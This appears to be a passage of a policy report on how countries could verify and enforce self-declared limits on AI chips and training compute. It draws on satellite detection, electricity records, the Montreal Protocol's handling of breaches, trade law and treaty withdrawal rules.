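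Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellite detection as reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide the site. The figure comes from a single study of a computer program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the study's sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

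At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days. The table compares such a site with four possible caps.

| Cap | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Approximate power | Time a site with 10,000 H100s would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 325 | 0.3 megawatts | 3 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3,250 | 3 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 32,500 | 32 megawatts | 292 days |
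| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 325,000 | 325 megawatts | 8 years |

A cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is therefore far easier to check from outside than one of 10<sup>24</sup>. To break the higher cap in 90 days at a single site, a developer would need a data centre more than 30 times the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. A developer using a site just small enough to escape detection would need eight years, and by then its model would be obsolete. Breaking the lower cap requires only a few hundred chips, and the building that held them would probably look ordinary in a satellite image.

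Maravia's cap of 10<sup>26</sup> is a borderline case. A run on slightly fewer than 10,000 H100s would take about ten months to reach it, which is slow but possible. Newer chips would help a violator because they do more work per watt, and the limit on satellite detection depends on a site's power. By Nvidia's ratings, a site with Blackwell chips could do roughly 1.6 times as much computing on the same power.

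Deliberate concealment makes detection less certain at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed a training cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month but would have to stay hidden for almost ten months to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. A developer could also spread a run over several smaller sites. Satellites might miss all of them, so investigators would have to rely more on tracking the chips.

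### Electricity records and human sources

Electricity companies can look for undeclared data centres among customers whose demand is large and barely changes between day and night, but many factories and cryptocurrency mines use power the same way. American officials have identified 137 mining sites in the United States, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Anyone searching for a small site would have far too many candidates to inspect from electricity records alone.

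The records are more useful when combined with satellite images. Investigators could begin with buildings that have both a steady load and unusual cooling equipment. Foreign governments would need local electricity companies to cooperate, but the draft treaty suggests that countries may share such data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

Secret projects also need staff. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many who built and maintained the data centres. A whistleblower programme could encourage staff to report secret projects by offering rewards, anonymous reporting and regular private meetings with inspectors. Governments could set one up quickly because it needs no new technology.

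It is hard to know how well such a programme would work. A government that wanted to cheat could choose a small, loyal team, and employees who reported the cheating might go to prison. If AI systems could do more of the research, fewer people would know about a project.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations in another country without its consent, and they have often told the IAEA about nuclear violations. But an agency may refuse to reveal how it knows something, so other countries may have to take its word. Countries with small agencies would depend on countries with larger ones. A third country might reasonably trust the United States and China to look hard for each other's violations, though each would also have a reason to exaggerate what it found.

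### How air measurements exposed banned CFC-11

Air measurements gave the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, a source of evidence that no government controlled. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used widely to make foam. Countries agreed to end its production by 2010, and they had reported production close to zero since 2006. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated from air measurements that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012.

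The estimate was uncertain because changes in the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent rise. But the increase seemed unrelated to CFC-11 made before the ban, such as the gas in old foam, so someone was probably producing it again.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then traced much of the gas to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded growing spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the researchers used weather data to simulate where that air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical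 have been traced to China*.

Field investigators had already found part of the explanation. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that the campaign group had found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers the year before. Chinese authorities closed some illegal factories (The Conversation, 2019). By 2019, global emissions were back to about their 2008–2012 level.

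Researchers reported the global increase more than five years after it began and needed another year to trace part of it to eastern China. They couldn't locate the rest as precisely because the monitoring network had large gaps, and they couldn't tell from air measurements which companies were responsible. Even so, they had strong evidence that the national reports were incomplete, and they didn't need China's permission to collect it.

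AI training leaves no signal comparable to CFC-11, an industrial chemical that lasts for decades and spreads around the world. A distant station can detect CFC-11 long after a factory releases it. Training mainly produces heat, which looks the same as heat from other computing and fades soon after the chips stop. The traffic that would identify a training run stays on cables inside the data centre, and the finished model is a file that its owner can keep secret. A country that completed a prohibited run last year may therefore have left no trace that outsiders can measure today.

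Chip production may be the best substitute. Montzka and colleagues compared countries' reports with what was in the air, and a receiving body could compare the chips countries declare with the number factories have made. If factories had made 20 million chips and countries had declared 17 million, investigators would know that about 3 million were missing, but not which country had them. The comparison would require declarations from nearly every country with many chips and honest production figures from every manufacturer, including those in China.

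### How far existing tools can go

Researchers disagree about whether governments could verify a training cap soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that many agreements are probably verifiable even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. But it acknowledges that most of the methods it describes need years of research.

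In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that countries could already verify many kinds of AI agreement, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. They rate rules on what data centres compute, such as a training cap, as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust.

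The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed even more about hardware that rival states could use to verify each other's AI activity. The most optimistic thought it could be in production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic expected "total impossibility".

How well inspectors can check a cap depends on how low it is. For Maravia, with 47,000 declared chips and a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, inspectors could probably check the known data centres reasonably well using chip counts, power readings and logs tested against other records. Satellites would give some protection against a large hidden site. With a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, inspectors would need almost perfect logs and a reliable way to find a few hundred chips anywhere in the country, and no existing method provides either.

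Protecting secrets may be harder than solving the technical problems, especially at sites that armed forces use. Even a simple monitoring device could contain hidden parts for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple design, watch the devices being made and take random samples apart. The methods that would protect secrets best, such as trusted clusters and secure chips, are among the least developed.

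Monitoring would be expensive too. Precise measurements might require a sensor on every AI chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One sensor per server rack would cost much less but make undeclared work easier to hide. Research funding has been small by comparison. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main hardware designs, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general.

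If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the country can switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort to argue that governments can control declared chips, and they consider hidden capacity the more serious problem. But their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, and few governments would agree to shut down a working data centre because a rival doubted its use.

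A country with a self-declared limit could choose which checks to allow. Maravia might let inspectors count its chips and read its power meters but not re-run its developer's work. Its neighbours would then have fairly good evidence of how much computing its known data centres could do, but weaker evidence of what computing those centres had actually done. The neighbours could still search for hidden sites with their own satellites without Maravia's consent.

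## What can be done when a limit is exceeded

Suppose the imaginary country Maravia has a ceiling of 25,000 H100-equivalents and its neighbours conclude that it imported 28,000. Before they decide how to respond, they need to find out why. The ministry may have miscounted, filed late or lost control of its licences, or the government may have deliberately ignored the limit. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, have recently dealt with all of these problems.

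### Why a country appears to be over its limit

In November 2025 the treaty's members found that Zambia had exceeded its limit on HFC refrigerants by 23%. Zambia then discovered that it had counted some refrigerants twice, once as mixtures and once as their ingredients. UNEP reports that the corrected figures, which Zambia checked against official import records, were within the limit, and the treaty's compliance committee closed the case. A ministry could make the same mistake with AI chips by counting them both on their own and as parts of servers.

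Such mistakes are common. By July 2026, six countries that had seemed to exceed their limits had corrected their data, and two others had obtained new baselines that brought them within their limits. If the receiving body had imposed penalties as soon as the figures arrived, it would have punished all eight countries.

A reminder is usually the right response to late data. The Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe all missed the deadline for their 2024 figures, which later showed that they had stayed within their limits. But a country can also file late to hide a breach, so Maravia's declaration cuts its import limit to zero after six months without data.

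Weak administration takes longer to fix. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, where tourism is increasing the demand for cooling, exceeded its 2024 HFC limit by 82%. It then cut its import quota so sharply that technicians struggled to get enough gas for repairs, and it had to raise the quota again in 2026. A fine would not have improved the country's records or trained its technicians.

Even a deliberate breach can be temporary and open. Israel lifted its import limits on HCFCs, an older group of refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, for military and medical uses during a wartime emergency. It used 2.7 times its limit in 2024, reported the breach itself, and was well under the limit in 2025. A compliance committee under the Convention on Biological Diversity suggested asking whether a breach was wilful and whether the country had tried to comply. For AI, others would also need to ask whether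 the breach was continuing, because a government could promise to cooperate while its developer finished a prohibited training run.

### The ozone treaty's response to a breach

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), any country can start a case against another by sending evidence to the secretariat, which forwards it to the accused country within two weeks. That country normally has three months to reply, and the case must reach the Implementation Committee within six months. The secretariat can also raise a problem it finds in a country's reports, and countries can report themselves.

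The committee consists of ten countries and normally meets twice a year. It looks for an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations, but only the meeting of all the treaty's members can decide what to do. Committee members can visit a country if it invites them, though a secretariat official said in July 2026 that, as far as he knew, they had never done so.

A country in breach normally submits a plan with yearly targets. Saint Vincent first proposed to return to compliance by 2035, but the other members considered that far too late, and its new plan sets a target of 2027. Countries can still take years to carry out their plans. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, Libya introduced a promised ban on imports of HCFC equipment in March 2025, almost ten years after the treaty's members accepted its plan.

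The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three kinds of response to a breach: assistance, cautions, and the suspension of rights under the treaty. Assistance comes largely from a fund for developing countries, which will have $695 million for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Members first formally used the third response in November 2025, when they suspended HCFC trade with North Korea.

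North Korea used 72.27 tonnes of HCFCs in 2019, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, which was above its limit of 70.2. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* records that the fund had approved $23.6 million to help the country comply. North Korea promised to use no more than 33.20 tonnes in 2023 but used 57.76, according to *Decision XXXVII/12*. It also made 24.77 tonnes after promising to make none.

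The suspension came six years after the first breach and probably has little effect, since no member had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021. North Korea called the suspension unacceptable and said UN sanctions had blocked the equipment and money it needed. By July 2026 it had not reported its 2025 figures.

Political disputes can also interrupt the procedure. A dispute over one region's seat on the committee held up the members' meeting in November 2025, IISD reports. Members did not fill five of the ten seats until an extraordinary meeting in July 2026. Governments would probably fight even harder over seats on a committee that could judge the United States or China.

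Victor assessed the procedure after its first six years and concluded that it had already contributed significantly to the treaty's success. Russia's case supports this. When Russia could not stop making CFCs on time in the 1990s, the other members restricted its CFC exports and foreign donors paid to close its factories. These measures stopped production by the end of 2000, though it is hard to tell whether the money or the pressure mattered more. The record on HFCs is less settled. EIA (2025), the campaign group that found illegal CFC-11 use in China, counted 14 of 122 countries with consumption above their baselines, but some of these cases may be reporting mistakes.

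### Trade restrictions on countries that stay out

The treaty is tougher on countries that don't join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They could exempt a non-member that met the same limits and supplied data to prove it, so staying outside brought no trading advantage.

Every country has since joined the treaty, and South Korea is a common example of one that joined to protect its exports. But China and India joined only after richer countries agreed to create the assistance fund, and substitutes for CFCs became cheaper at about the same time. The trade restrictions probably helped, but they weren't the only reason countries joined.

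Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would put similar pressure on countries that stay outside an AI regime. Unless suppliers also required buyers to declare a limit, a country that broke its declared limit could face penalties while one that never declared any could keep buying chips.

### Tools for AI limits and who controls them

| Response | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published query | The receiving body | The country can ignore it |
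| Deduction from next year's limit | The country itself | It can declare a higher limit to compensate |
| Refusal of licences | Maravia's ministry for imports, supplier governments for exports | Chips already installed keep working |
| Suspension of chip supply | The United States, Taiwan and a few other countries with essential suppliers | The country may start making its own chips |
| Suspension of cloud access | Cloud companies and their governments | It affects only developers that rent abroad |
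| Release from others' limits | Each of the other countries | Total computing power may rise |

A query should come first, because it takes little effort and gives the country a chance to correct a mistake. If Maravia did import 3,000 chips too many, it could deduct them from next year's ceiling, leaving 22,000. Its neighbours should calculate the deduction from the lower of the two years' ceilings, so that Maravia can't cancel it by declaring a new ceiling of 28,000. Under the drug treaty, exporters can also be told to stop shipments, and under CITES, members can recommend suspending trade.

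A deduction makes less sense for a training run. If Maravia's developer trains a model with twice the permitted compute, using less next time does not remove the model. The government could stop the developer from releasing the model or order it to delete the weights. But others could not be sure that no copy survived, so the best time to act is before the run ends.

Chip suppliers have unusual power because there are so few of them. In Belfield's comparison, the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. A mid-sized importer would have few other sources of chips if the American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments agreed to cut it off.

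But halting deliveries would not stop Maravia from training on the chips it already has. Cutting off rented computing power works faster, because a cloud provider can close an account in minutes. The United States could punish most other countries in these ways because it controls much of the market for both chips and cloud computing. Few countries could punish the United States, though China has some leverage through its exports of rare earths, which chip-making equipment needs.

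When one of the largest countries exceeds its limit, the only response that works is to release other countries from theirs, since a rival can raise its own ceiling. The increase should be no larger than the breach. If one country exceeds its ceiling by 10,000 chips, its rival might raise its own by 10,000, which would punish the breach without ending all restraint. However, if both countries adopted limits because they feared dangerous AI, this response would add to the danger.

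A receiving body could also refer a serious case to another authority. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the IAEA can't punish a country and has to leave sanctions to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can both veto the Council's sanctions, so neither would need to fear them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans, but would also let countries use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. Few governments would accept a voluntary limit if exceeding it could expose them to sabotage or attack.

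### When a penalty deters a breach

If a government weighs the costs and benefits, a penalty should deter it when:

Probability of detection × loss if detected > gain from the breach

Suppose a breach would be worth $1 billion to Maravia. Its operators are carrying out a two-year expansion, and each month of chip deliveries is worth $100 million to the country. If suppliers discovered the breach two months into the expansion and stopped deliveries, Maravia would lose 22 months of deliveries, worth $2.2 billion. If they discovered it after 22 months, Maravia would lose only $200 million, because most of the chips would already have arrived.

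| Chance of detection | Expected loss if found after 2 months | Expected loss if found after 22 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.98 billion | $180 million |
| 30% | $660 million | $60 million |

The expected loss exceeds the gain only when the chance of detection after two months is 90%. If the chance is 30%, the loss would have to exceed $3.3 billion even if detection were quick. A delay can also increase the gain, because the developer has more time to use its model before anyone responds.

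Detecting a breach has no effect unless others act on it. If Maravia thinks its suppliers are only as likely as not to stop deliveries, the expected loss in the best case falls to $990 million, just below the gain. Suppliers that would lose sales have a reason to hesitate, so an automatic rule announced in advance would deter better than a decision after each breach.

Larger penalties are a poor substitute for better detection when countries choose their own limits. A government that fears a severe penalty, especially for a mistake, can declare a much higher limit or none at all. If leaders expect an AI lead to last, even the largest realistic penalty may not deter them from exceeding their limit, so suppliers would have to withhold chips before a breach.

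### What trade law allows

Restrictions on chip trade must also comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) law. Article XI of the GATT, the WTO's main agreement on goods, generally prohibits limits on imports and exports other than duties, taxes and similar charges. Maravia's import ceiling could therefore violate Article XI even though Maravia chose it, and so could a supplier's refusal to license exports. A cap on training compute or installed chips is less likely to violate it if the cap treats foreign and domestic chips alike, because it regulates how chips are used inside the country rather than trade at the border.

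Article XXI makes an exception for measures that a government "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. It covers only certain measures, including those that concern supplies for armed forces and those taken during an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could review whether such an emergency existed. The United States insists that each government decides this for itself. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022.

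The security exception suits a supplier worried about military use better than a country that limits its own imports to slow AI development. That country might rely instead on Article XX, which allows measures necessary to protect human life, but it would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. In a 2014 case, China tried to justify export quotas on rare earths partly as conservation and lost, because the quotas favoured its own industry. A country that restricted chip exports for safety but let domestic companies use chips without limit could face the same objection. Remote access to models would probably come under the WTO's separate agreement on services.

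The WTO's Safeguards Agreement also bans voluntary export restraints, such as Japan's limit on car exports. The ban targets arrangements that protect an industry in the importing country. It probably wouldn't cover an export ceiling that Maravia adopted for safety, but it probably would cover one adopted because a neighbour wanted to shield its own AI developers. Maravia could reduce the risk of a dispute by stating its reasons in its declaration.

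WTO members must notify the organisation of their quantitative restrictions every two years and report changes within six months. A country with a ceiling on chip imports or exports would therefore already have somewhere to report it. But six months is too slow for monitoring AI, and the WTO would not check whether the country had stayed within its ceiling.

Trade law is a weak obstacle to restrictions in practice. The WTO acts on a restriction only if a member complains, and suppliers that want Maravia to keep its ceiling have no reason to complain. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

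### Leaving an agreement

Some governments may prefer to leave an agreement openly rather than break it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how countries could relax or end a joint cap on training compute. He assumes that NATO members and China have signed it, that none can shut down another's chips, and that a breach would mainly damage the offending country's reputation.

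None of the earlier nuclear, naval, environmental and other treaties Finke examined set conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had succeeded. They mostly set rules for a country that wanted to leave early. Finke proposes a five-year agreement with a new organisation that would work out when larger training runs could safely resume. Its conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

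Finke would let a country withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Roughly seven in ten of 86 international agreements in a study he cites had longer notice periods. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

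A notice period protects the other countries only if the departing country keeps to the cap until it leaves. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 without waiting for the treaty's withdrawal period. Wasil and colleagues report that both sides said they would keep to the limits on nuclear weapons, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so. A developer that already has 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month, so four months' notice would give little protection if inspectors had to leave on the first day.

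Maravia's declaration has a weaker notice rule than Finke's proposal. An increase in the limit takes effect on the next 1 January, so the ministry could announce one in late December and have it apply within days. A minimum notice period of four months would prevent this. An increase announced in October, for example, could not take effect until the second January after the announcement.

### A revocable declaration or a treaty

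The main argument for a treaty is that it can make restraint mutual. A country that gives up large training runs wants assurance that its rival will do the same, and a treaty can include inspections and agreed penalties. Breaking it also violates international law. But countries can still withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though some states don't accept that it was valid.

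A treaty takes longer to negotiate and change than a declaration, and better training methods could weaken its cap before talks end. A government may also be more willing to try a limit it can reverse. Finke argues that countries are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control.

A state's declaration can be harder to revoke than the state intended. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly promising to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court relied on France's apparent intention to be bound, so Maravia should state whether its limit is a legal commitment and how it may change that limit.

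For a mid-sized importer like Maravia, a revocable declaration with several months' notice is probably enough. Its neighbours would learn about a change before it took effect, and its suppliers could refuse to sell it more chips. The United States and China would need more from each other, because neither could easily undo the other's lead after a breach. They could begin by exchanging revocable limits set well above current levels, but a limit that required either country to give up its next generation of models would probably need a treaty with inspections that continued through the notice period.
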